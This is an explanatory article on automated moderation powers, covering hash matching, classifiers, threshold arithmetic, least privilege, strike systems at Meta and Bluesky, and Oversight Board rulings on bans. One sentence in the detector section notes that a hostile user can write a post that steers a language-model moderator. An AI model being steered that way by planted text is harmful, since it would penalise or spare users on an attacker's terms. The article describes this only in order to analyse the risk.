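# Limits on the powers of automated moderation systems

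## What automated moderation systems do and what powers they hold

Automated moderation uses software to judge whether a post, an account or a payment breaks a service's rules, and to act on that judgement. Social networks, chat apps, payment firms and banks rely on it because no staff could review everything on a large service. The software can take minor actions, such as placing a warning over a photograph, and serious ones, such as permanently closing an account, withholding its owner's money, or starting a report that ends up with the police.

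An automated decision system is software that turns a signal about content or behaviour into an action, with or without a person in between. A power (security engineers say "privilege") is an action against a user or account that the system is technically able to take and that its operator has authorised. The harm from wrong decisions depends on how often the system errs and on which powers it holds. Operators choose these separately, although discussions of moderation often conflate them.

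### From upload to appeal

Most platforms keep the workings of their moderation systems secret. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a running log of its moderation actions, and in 2024 it also released the code of the rules that its software applies. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used both to reconstruct how the company's default system handles an image. In their data, Bluesky had applied a self-harm label to posts in which users shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery's history.

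Moderation of such a picture begins with a signal, which here is the upload but elsewhere may be another user's complaint or a burst of odd activity. Bluesky sends the image to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers, and Hive returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual concepts, including self-harm, blood and sexual activity. Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, then applies its decision rules. It attaches the self-harm label if the self-harm score reaches 0.96, and it ignores any score that has no rule. The label leads to an action, which by default is a warning that Bluesky's app puts in front of the picture. Half of all self-harm labels arrive within about ten seconds of the post. By Bluesky's own count, people apply only 8% of them, so software probably mislabelled the photograph, though an outsider cannot confirm any single case.

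The last two stages are notice and appeal. Notice means telling the user what happened and why. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation action in a public database, and Singh and colleagues note that the most common reason there is a catch-all for other violations of the provider's terms. A user who learns only that has little basis for an appeal, in which someone reviews the case again. Bluesky has a separate label for sexual drawings, and its log shows that the company has applied it mostly when users contested how the software had labeled their art. This correction came a median of 10.8 days after posting, including the time the user took to complain, compared with a median of 5.5 seconds for the "porn" label.

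Bluesky may have changed its rules since it published them. But when Singh and colleagues ran the 2024 code on 336 images that carried automated labels, it flagged 311 of them, so the reconstruction is probably close.

### Four kinds of detector

Matching compares an upload with a library of material that someone has already judged harmful. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists shared libraries for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate image abuse. Matching typically fails by missing new material. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which large platforms use, recognises altered copies of known abuse images, but *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on analysing child-exploitation cases, notes that such tools cannot detect an image that nobody has catalogued.

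A trained classifier learns from many labelled examples to estimate how closely a new item resembles a category, so it can catch material that is not in any library. It misjudges look-alikes and material that its training examples covered poorly. Singh and colleagues found film stills flagged as graphic and body art flagged as self-harm. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. EFF does not say what total that percentage refers to.

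Written rules are conditions a person has spelled out, such as a list of banned words, a limit on messages per hour, or Bluesky's cut-off of 0.96. They are easy to audit, but they miss whatever their writer left out. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful images that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases a relevant score fell short of its cut-off, and in the other 14 the classifier had responded strongly to a concept Bluesky had no rule for.

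A language model can compare a post with the platform's policy, supplied as plain text, and give a verdict with reasons. This lets it consider context that is not covered by a fixed rule. However, small changes in the wording of its instructions can alter its verdict, and a hostile user can write a post that steers it.

### How two unrelated images come to match

A matching system needs a compact code, or hash, for every image. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash describes how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

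*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) tested one such algorithm, PDQ, which Facebook had released that year. PDQ shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring areas, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns. It keeps a 16-by-16 grid of the resulting values and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest, which gives a 256-bit code. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ (the Hamming distance). Two images picked at random should differ in about 128 positions. PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

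On 225,887 images from Australian police investigations, the method did well against mild changes, matching 99.96% of copies saved in a different format. It did worse against rougher changes, missing just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture could also prevent a match.

False matches arise because the code keeps the coarse layout of light and dark and discards the detail. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, gives examples from pHash, the older 64-bit algorithm that inspired PDQ. A bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, fell into the kind of cluster where codes differ by a single bit. Pictures with horizontal stripes also grouped together, whatever their subject. PDQ's longer code should make such false matches rarer, and it comes with a quality score that marks pictures too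 uniform to be useful. A chessboard is not uniform, so it may well pass that check. Discord, the chat platform, acknowledged in PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* that its similarity matching can produce false positives, though it did not name its algorithm there.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls these accidents hash collisions and recommends that a person verify matches. It also warns that an attacker can cause a collision deliberately by altering a harmless image so that the system matches it to a harmful one. Loosening the match to catch more altered copies makes collisions more likely. Dalins and colleagues found that recognising cropped images with PDQ would require storing extra codes for each picture and accepting distances of nearly 60, which would produce more false matches.

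### Errors and thresholds

A false positive is a post or account that the system wrongly treats as a violation. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and recall is the share of all violations that the system flags. The action threshold is the probability of a violation above which the system takes a given action. In practice, the system uses a classifier's score in place of that probability, but a score of 0.96 does not necessarily mean a 96% chance that the post breaks a rule. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

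Singh and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, human annotators agreed that 837 were harmful, a precision of 0.837. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts they found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 0.222. The recall therefore rests on only 27 posts. The precision comes from a sample with about 111 posts for each of nine labels, whereas in reality "porn" (precision 1.000) accounts for most of Bluesky's labels and "rude" (precision 0.509) for about 2%. Weighting each label by its real volume gives a precision of about 0.95. Many of the disputed "rude" posts were also replies, which the annotators judged without seeing the conversation. A single accuracy figure for a moderation system is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a particular user, who may be posting in the category that the system handles worst.

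### The powers, from mildest to gravest

The table sets out the main powers in rough order of severity.

| Power | What the user loses | Can the platform undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label or warning | Some viewers, and some standing with the rest | Yes, at once |
| Reduced reach | Audience, often without knowing it | Yes for the future; the missed views do not come back |
| Removal of a post | The post, its comments and the links that led to it | Usually, if the platform kept a copy; the moment may have passed |
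| Loss of a feature, such as live video or commenting | One function, while the rest of the account works | Yes |
| Timed suspension | All use of the account for hours, days or weeks | It ends by itself; the lost time does not return |
| Permanent disablement | Every post, contact and message, and access to other services that use the same login | Only if the platform still has the data and agrees to reopen the account |
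| Withheld money | Earnings or a balance, and with them perhaps the means to pay rent or suppliers | The platform can release the money later, but cannot undo a missed payment |
| Change of account ownership | Control of the account and the privacy of everything in it | The platform can return the account; it cannot take back what the new holder has read or sent |
| Police report | Privacy and reputation, possibly liberty | No; a correction can follow, but the police have already read the report |

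The middle of this order is open to dispute. A week without sales income may hurt a shopkeeper more than permanently losing a personal account would, and an indefinite suspension is effectively a closure. Most of the milder powers affect one item or one function, while disabling an account affects everything the user has ever put in it, nearly all of which is within the rules even when the violation was real.

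Platforms also combine powers. Some impose heavier penalties as recorded violations add up, as Meta does with its strikes. Others attach several consequences to one finding. For example, a platform that finds a match with known child abuse material may remove the material, close the account and file a report. United States law requires a service that discovers such material to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police.

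### The same score, a different action

Each platform chooses what action follows from a score. By default, Bluesky shows a picture labelled "nudity" with a badge, puts a warning in front of one labelled "self-harm", and hides a post labelled "porn", though users can change these settings. Another customer of Hive could buy the same scores and write a rule that closes the account at 0.96. In the sample that Singh and colleagues checked, 102 of the 111 self-harm labels were right and 9 were wrong. With the same detector, threshold and precision, those 9 mistakes put warnings in front of pictures on Bluesky but would close 9 people's accounts under the other rule.

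Bluesky seems to use its heavier power, the takedown, more slowly. Takedowns came a median of 8.5 hours after the post, which Singh and colleagues read as a sign of human involvement. Delay is imperfect evidence of this, because software that processes a queue in batches would also cause it.

Under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that EFF promotes, companies should use automated processes to identify content, remove it or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of those processes. The same test applies to all three actions. A platform could read "sufficiently" as calling for more confidence when the penalty is harsher, but the text does not require this.

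### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under its principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the powers the job requires. A program that puts warnings on violent pictures needs permission to write labels. If it has no permission to close accounts, a wrong score can lead to a wrong label but not to a closed account.

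Fail-safe defaults, another of their principles, means that a system refuses access unless someone has expressly granted it, so an oversight leaves access denied. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, through which outsiders cannot enter and which insiders may use only in an emergency. In moderation, the user's account is the thing to protect, and the program needs permission to act on it. If a classifier crashes or a review queue overflows, the account should therefore stay as it was. The analogy is imperfect because leaving everything unchanged also leaves an image of child abuse on view. A platform can address this by hiding the image and leaving the account alone until a person has reviewed the case.

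Separation of privilege means that no single party should be able to carry out a sufficiently important action alone. A moderation system might need a reviewer's approval or another detector's agreement before it acts. This second check helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to misread the same photograph, and a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes adds no protection. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and they explain that such rules create an opportunity for human judgement.

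All three principles restrict programs but don't change the company's own authority over its users. They also take the definition of the program's job as given, although that definition affects which powers the program gets. If a platform defines the job as finding suspect images, the program will need few permissions, but defining it as getting rid of offenders already grants the power to ban.

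## Why the same error costs more when the system has more power

An operator that lets a program close accounts must also decide how likely a violation must be before the program closes one. The operator can calculate this threshold if it can estimate, even roughly, the good a correct ban does and the damage a mistaken one does.

### Deriving the action threshold

Let p be the probability that a flagged account really breaks the rules. Let B be the harm that an action prevents when the account does break them, and C the harm that the same action does to an innocent user. On average, acting prevents pB of harm and inflicts (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm only if pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

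p > C / (B + C)

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of a low-cost commercial moderation model, gives the same formula for removing comments. Its main example treats a missed toxic comment as five times as bad as a wrongful removal, so the threshold is only about 0.17. For more serious actions, wrongly acting does more harm relative to failing to act, which raises the threshold. The values below are illustrative and do not come from any platform. One unit is the harm of wrongly removing one post.

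| Action | B | C | Threshold | Correct actions needed to offset one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 190 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Permanent ban that also locks the user's money and files | 10 | 990 | 0.99 | 99 |

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a platform usually has a milder option, such as removing the post and leaving the account open. Compared with removal, a ban prevents 6 more units of harm but does 189 more units of harm if the user is innocent. The threshold for choosing the ban over removal is therefore about 0.97.

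In this example, locking someone's money and files adds 800 units to C and nothing to B. So if the platform can ban someone without locking their money and files, no level of confidence justifies doing both. A fraudster's balance may contain victims' money, and locking it would then prevent some harm, but the operator should have to show that before the program gets the power.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and charged likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). If Meta had derived the 95% from the formula, it would have been treating wrongly banning one advertiser as 19 times as bad as leaving one fraudster alone.

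Revenue also seems to have played a part. According to one document, Meta barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. That limit counted revenue lost from blocking real scams as well as from blocking legitimate advertisements by mistake. An operator that subtracts its own lost income from B will set a higher threshold than its users would choose. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

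### When violators are rare

Even an accurate detector can fall far short of these thresholds if few accounts break the rules. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent accounts. That produces 95,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones, a precision of about 49%, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent.

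How much this matters depends on what a flag does. The next table adds values for a label (B = 1, C = 0.1) and a week's suspension (B = 5, C = 10), which are also illustrative.

| Each flag brings | Harm prevented | Harm to innocent users | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | 95,000 | 9,990 | +85,010 |
| A week's suspension | 475,000 | 999,000 | −524,000 |
| A permanent ban | 950,000 | 18,981,000 | −18,031,000 |

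The same 99,900 mistakes do 1,900 times as much harm when they lead to bans as when they lead to labels. For the bans to do as much good as harm, the detector would have to catch as many violators while wrongly flagging no more than 5,000 innocent users, or about one in 20,000. Even then, the platform could do better by applying the threshold to each account, because precision is an average over all flagged accounts. A batch with 95% precision may contain many near-certain cases and some accounts that are only 60% likely to be violators, which the platform should not ban.

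Meta's error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of all posts or as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

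Under the values above, 91% precision would be more than enough for removing posts but too low for banning people. The published figures cannot show whether Meta's bans are justified, however. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure so that each piece of content counts once, whatever the penalty, and accounts are not counted.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on rare violations. Trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and only 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time. The researchers tested the best available classifier for each of eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were merely offensive, with profane or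 aggressive language but no attack on a protected group.

The classifiers ranked hateful tweets well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. On those averages, though, only about one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful. Such scores are accurate enough to decide what a reviewer reads first, but far too inaccurate to justify banning anyone.

### One account, many services

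An error rate counts a wrong decision once, even if that decision takes away several things. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 she learned that Meta had flagged both her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, citing the New York Times). Losing only one account would have left the couple a way to reach some of their customers.

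When a finding on one service locks the user out of others, C rises but the evidence stays the same. Suppose the login in the illustrative ban gives access to three more services, each worth as much to the user as the first. C rises from 190 to 760, and if B is still 10, the threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.987. An operator that set its threshold when the login covered one service should therefore revisit it whenever it adds another service to the login. B may rise too, since a fraudster who loses one service can move to the next, but that is a reason to check for fraud on the other services before banning the user from them.

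### One bug, thousands of users

Software also makes mistakes differently from people. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each check 100 innocent accounts a day and wrongly ban 1% of them, independently of one another. The service will wrongly ban about 1,000 people a day, rarely fewer than 940 or more than 1,060. If a program instead checks the same 100,000 accounts each day, makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, and bans everyone on the remaining day, its long-run error rate is also 1%, but all 100,000 errors happen on the same day.

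An engineer could delete those errors the same afternoon if they were labels, but if they were bans, 100,000 people would need their accounts restored at once by an appeals team that normally handles a small fraction of that number. Each person would wait longer, so C itself would be higher on the bad day, an increase that average error rates do not show.

Real failures have been less extreme. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug caused false positives to rise by more than 100% during "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta does not say how many posts or people the bug affected. Similarly, a single flaw behind Discord's mistaken bans over pictures of grids affected around 8,200 users. Human reviewers can also repeat an error when they all follow the same faulty instruction, but a single reviewer's slip affects only one case.

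### Scores near 0.99

The formula works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99 of every 100 posts scored 0.99 break the rules. Recent tests suggest that many moderation models are badly calibrated at the top of the scale, where thresholds for severe actions lie.

Yadav ran one commercial model on 142,658 online comments from a dataset that records the share of human raters who found each comment toxic. When the model scored a comment at 0.97, only 49% of raters on average found it toxic. Refitting the scores to the raters' judgements cut the average gap between the two on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still far too large for a threshold of 0.95. The share of raters who object to a comment is not quite the probability that it breaks a rule, since people disagree in good faith about sarcasm and coded language. But a platform that treated a score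 of 0.97 as that probability would be making a serious mistake. With the illustrative values for a ban, acting at a true probability of 0.97 gains an average of 4 units per account, while acting at 0.49 loses 92.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that all six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. Hu corrected this by temperature scaling, which converts a probability to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted to each model, and converts back. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A stated probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 with the smallest constant and about 0.63 with the largest. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and takes almost no effort to apply.

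The calibration does not automatically transfer to a real service, however, because about half of the items in Hu's test were harmful. Suppose a corrected score of 0.99 on such a test means a 99% chance of a violation. If only one account in a thousand is violating, and the model scores violating and non-violating accounts as it did in the test, an account with the same score has about a 9% chance of violating. A platform therefore has to calibrate on its own traffic and recalibrate when that traffic changes.

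Hu's six models are also small, open and from older generations, and larger ones may be better calibrated. Yadav compared 14 frontier models and found average calibration gaps from 0.05 to 0.19, but on just 56 comments. That is too few to show much about how reliable a score of 0.99 is. A tester needs about 300 top-scored cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that a model errs in no more than 1% of such cases.

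Guard models are language models trained to detect harmful content, and a more accurate one does not necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often such models are wrong while more than 90% confident. It reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, have less reliable confidence scores than its own model.

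Guard models that reason before they answer have a different weakness. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that one of them put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so an operator can hardly use them to pick out the surest cases. When the researchers limited the model to wrongly flagging 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, and that limit is ten times looser than the 0.1% in the example of 100 million accounts. A guard that gave its verdict without reasoning did much better, with a calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after fitting a single temperature.

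### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta has been moving moderation work from people to language models. In July 2026, its spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, Constantin reports. Roberts added that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times had raised with the company, so those cases are not evidence against the new ones.

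The figures come from Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times, attributes them to tests Meta has run since March. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, describes them as averages from internal tests. The Decoder's account does not include the sample size or the penalties the mistakes led to.

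Total harm to innocent users is the number of mistakes multiplied by the average harm of each. If the claim is true and the number of mistakes falls to 87% of what it was, an increase of about 15% in the average harm (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15) would cancel the gain.

If an automated system makes 13% fewer mistakes than staff, a small shift toward harsher penalties can cancel the benefit. Suppose 99% of mistakes are wrongly removed posts, which each do 1 unit of harm, and 1% are wrongful bans, which each do 190. The average harm per mistake is 2.89 units. If the share of bans rises from 1% to just over 1.2%, that average rises by 15%, and innocent users are no better off than before. An increase in the number of decisions can also cancel the benefit. If the 13% reduction is per decision, a system that makes 15% more decisions of the same kind makes about as many mistakes as the staff did.

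Some evidence suggests that account-level actions have increased. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The increase may reflect more people reporting to the group, and the counts do not show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

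Meta's 10% rise in violations caught is a benefit to weigh against the harm from mistakes, and it would outweigh that harm much more easily in a system that removes posts than in one that closes accounts. Suppose 90 of 100 post removals are correct. Catching 10% more violations would add 9 correct removals and prevent 36 units of harm, more than three times the harm from all 10 mistakes. If the same 100 decisions were bans, the 9 additional catches would prevent 90 units, less than half the harm from one wrongful ban.

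An average can also hide differences between kinds of violation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that, in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the company's models caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If results like that still hold, the improvement in some other categories must be smaller than 13%, and a few may have got worse. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the errors broken down by category and penalty.

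### The cost of acting too little

A platform can be justified in acting without near-certainty when B is very large. If leaving a violator alone does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful ban still does 190, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.16. Investment fraud and threats against a journalist may well be cases like this.

Platforms do leave up a great deal of harmful content. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months after they were posted, and that violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Meta estimated internally that it showed its users 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements each day, according to the Reuters articles that The Pulitzer Prizes collected. Meta's safety staff also estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. Stone said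 that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

B also shrinks the longer a platform waits to act, because acting cannot prevent harm that has already happened. In October 2024 hackers locked a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force out of her Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. She reported it at once, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000, and by the time Meta took the account offline, at least four other military colleagues had fallen for the scam.

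By then it must have been almost certain that something was wrong with the account. But its rightful owner was innocent, and she would have lost everything in it if Meta had banned it permanently. Meta could have stopped the fraud just as well, with far less harm to her, by freezing the account until it had worked out who was using it.

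## Strikes, temporary suspensions and permanent bans

Many platforms require their software to apply a series of penalties before it can close an account. A first violation brings a warning, later ones bring increasingly long restrictions, and only a user who keeps breaking the rules loses the account. Under such a scheme, the software cannot impose a permanent ban until it has recorded several violations, so a single wrong score cannot cause one.

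Requiring several strikes before closing an account can protect innocent users very well. Suppose a service has 100 million users who never break a rule, and each receives a false strike about once in ten years, at random. If one strike closed an account, about 9.5 million of them would lose theirs within a year. If it took five strikes in the same year, about eight people would, even though the detector is just as inaccurate.

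The calculation assumes that every violation goes through the steps and that mistakes fall on users at random. At Meta, neither is quite true.

### Meta's strike system

When Meta removes a post, it may also record a strike against the account. Whether it does depends on how severe the violation was, the context, and when the user published the post, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. For most violations, Meta does not count strikes on anything posted more than 90 days ago. For more severe ones, the limit is four years. If Meta removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as one strike. All strikes expire after a year. The 90-day limit is useful when Meta changes a detector, because software that rescanned old posts could otherwise give a long-standing user dozens of strikes in an afternoon.

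Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the penalties for most violations on Facebook. The first strike brings only a warning. Strikes two to six block particular features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time. The seventh stops the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later ones for 30. Users who violate stricter policies, such as the one on dangerous organisations, can also lose access to live video or advertising from the first strike.

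As a last step, Meta permanently disables accounts that reach a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones, as the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions independently. Meta does not clearly publish either number, and its pages are inconsistent about the steps before disablement. *Disabling accounts* mentions 30-day restrictions, or removal of the account, after five strikes, whereas another Meta page reserves the 30-day restriction for the tenth strike.

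Meta has made the lower steps more lenient. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), Meta announced higher thresholds for penalties in response to feedback from the Board and from the company's civil rights auditors, who wanted more focus on proportionality. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 Facebook began letting users erase a first strike by taking a short training course, and that Meta extended the offer to its other platforms that December. A user can take the course again after a year without violations. The offer does not cover serious violations such as sexual exploitation.

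### Bans after a single violation

Meta may also disable an account after one violation, regardless of the account's strike count, if it considers the violation egregious. The Oversight Board calls this a "one and done" approach. Meta's standard example is posting child sexual exploitation material. Human exploitation, dealing in high-risk drugs and threats that create a real risk of physical harm can also lead to a ban after one violation. Meta told the Board that it decides these cases individually, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

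Users can also be penalized without posting anything. Meta's *Disabling accounts* allows the company to disable an account or restrict its features because the user liked or saved violating content, or belonged to a group that Meta removed under its more severe policies. Meta's *Account Integrity* allows it to extend these penalties to other accounts that belong to the same person as a disabled one. This stops a banned harasser from continuing under another name, but it means that one mistaken ban can justify several more.

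In February 2026 Meta closed an Instagram account whose only content was its profile picture. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a 20th-century Romanian fascist movement, and the account's name contained a racial slur. Two users had reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta then removed it, recorded a severe strike, limited the account's features and disabled the account. Meta says it would only have removed the image if the user had shared it as a post, but that as a profile picture it indicated what the account was for. That is a reasonable inference about this account, but it means a judgement about purpose can turn a removal into a ban in one step, and human reviewers, like automated systems, can get that judgement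 wrong.

### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a disabled account

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban. Until then it had ruled only on individual pieces of content. Meta referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that the company had disabled in 2025.

The five posts Meta submitted date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Two showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Of the two that did not involve her, one aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians, and the other showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, claimed they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

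Meta did not act on the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first review, Meta removed the "whore" post and added a strike. It did not identify the two bullseye posts as threats until the second review, when it disabled the account and others linked to the same user. At that point the account was close to the strike threshold but had not reached it. Meta had already restricted it ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but these restrictions only stopped its owner from broadcasting live video.

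The Board upheld the ban. It read the bullseyes as literal, credible threats to shoot the journalist and as encouragement to others, and concluded that they had motivated followers to threaten her too. The owner was neither a political leader nor a public figure, so the Board saw no special public interest in hearing from him, and it treated his large following mainly as increasing the risk of violence. It also counted against him that he had continued despite repeated warnings and penalties. The Board therefore considered a permanent ban the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

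The Board was much less satisfied with the system that had produced the ban. Facebook can suspend users for increasing periods, but Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations. The only intermediate penalty on Instagram is the loss of live video, which is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers and which many of those accounts never use. For users who don't broadcast, the strike system amounts to a series of warnings followed by a ban. The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users could open their accounts but not post for a set period. This would stop the activity that caused the violation while letting an innocent user keep access to messages and photographs.

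The Board found a similar gap in the single-violation route, where Meta has no option between a permanent ban and the usual strike process. It said that where there are mitigating factors, a long temporary suspension might protect people as well as a permanent ban. It also thought the factors that guide Meta's reviewers were so broad that two reviewers could reach different outcomes on the same facts.

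The decision sets out principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Publish the rules for closing accounts, including which violations lead to an immediate ban and how many strikes lead to each penalty, and provide several levels of penalty.
- Tell users which rule they broke, what part automation played and whether a government asked for the action, and keep the reasons and the means of appeal available to people who are locked out.
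- Let users appeal in writing, and give human review priority in edge cases, above all after bans for a single violation.
- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Report how many accounts were closed for a single violation and how many through strikes.

None of these binds Meta. The Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make some in later account cases. SMEX, a digital-rights group that had submitted a comment, welcomed the decision and asked Meta to put everything about disabling accounts into one policy.

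### What Meta did afterwards

Meta had promised in January to implement the decision, but the decision upheld the ban and made no recommendations, so there was little to implement. Meta does not appear to have published a response to the principles. In late August 2026, nearly three months after the Board pointed out the contradiction, Meta's *Disabling accounts* still mentioned 30-day restrictions after five strikes.

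However, Meta has referred the Iron Guard case to the Board, which announced the case on 2 December 2026. The Board is asking for comments on how to weigh a user's name and profile picture when disabling an account, so the case may lead to its first formal recommendations on bans.

### Bluesky's severity levels

Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025) describes a scheme in which penalties increase with the severity of the violation, which is rated low-risk, moderate, high-risk or critical. A critical violation, one that threatens or encourages immediate real-world harm, brings a permanent ban at once, as does a pattern of behaviour that shows an intent to abuse the platform. Penalties also increase as an account's violations add up, from temporary suspension to a permanent ban.

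| | Facebook | Instagram | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minor violation | Usually a warning | Usually a warning | Warning or removal of the post |
| Steps before a ban | Loss of features, then 1, 3, 7 and 30 days without posting | Loss of live video for set periods | Temporary suspensions |
| Expiry of violations | After one year | After one year | Not stated |
| Number of violations that leads to a ban | No clear figure | No clear figure | Not stated, but notices are to show the distance to the next penalty |
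| Ban after one violation | Yes, if egregious | Yes, if egregious | Yes, if critical |

Facebook publishes more of its steps than Bluesky, but Bluesky promised to notify penalized users of the rule involved, the severity level, their total number of violations and how close they are to the next penalty. This notice may be more useful to someone who has just been penalized, because a user who knows that one more violation will mean a suspension has good reason to contest a false strike now. Both companies still ban users immediately for the most serious violations, so neither scheme protects a user whom the software wrongly places in that category.

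### Reports of wrongful bans

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had closed their own accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Most of the comments had little to do with the threatened journalist. Many commenters said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, that they could not appeal, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened a new account to pay for customer support, and Meta then closed that one for evading the first ban.

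In July 2026 the New York Times reported several cases. Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business depended on her accounts, appealed through the button in Meta's notice. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of the report. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened, as Constantin relates. Meta also reinstated an influencer, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him a second time.

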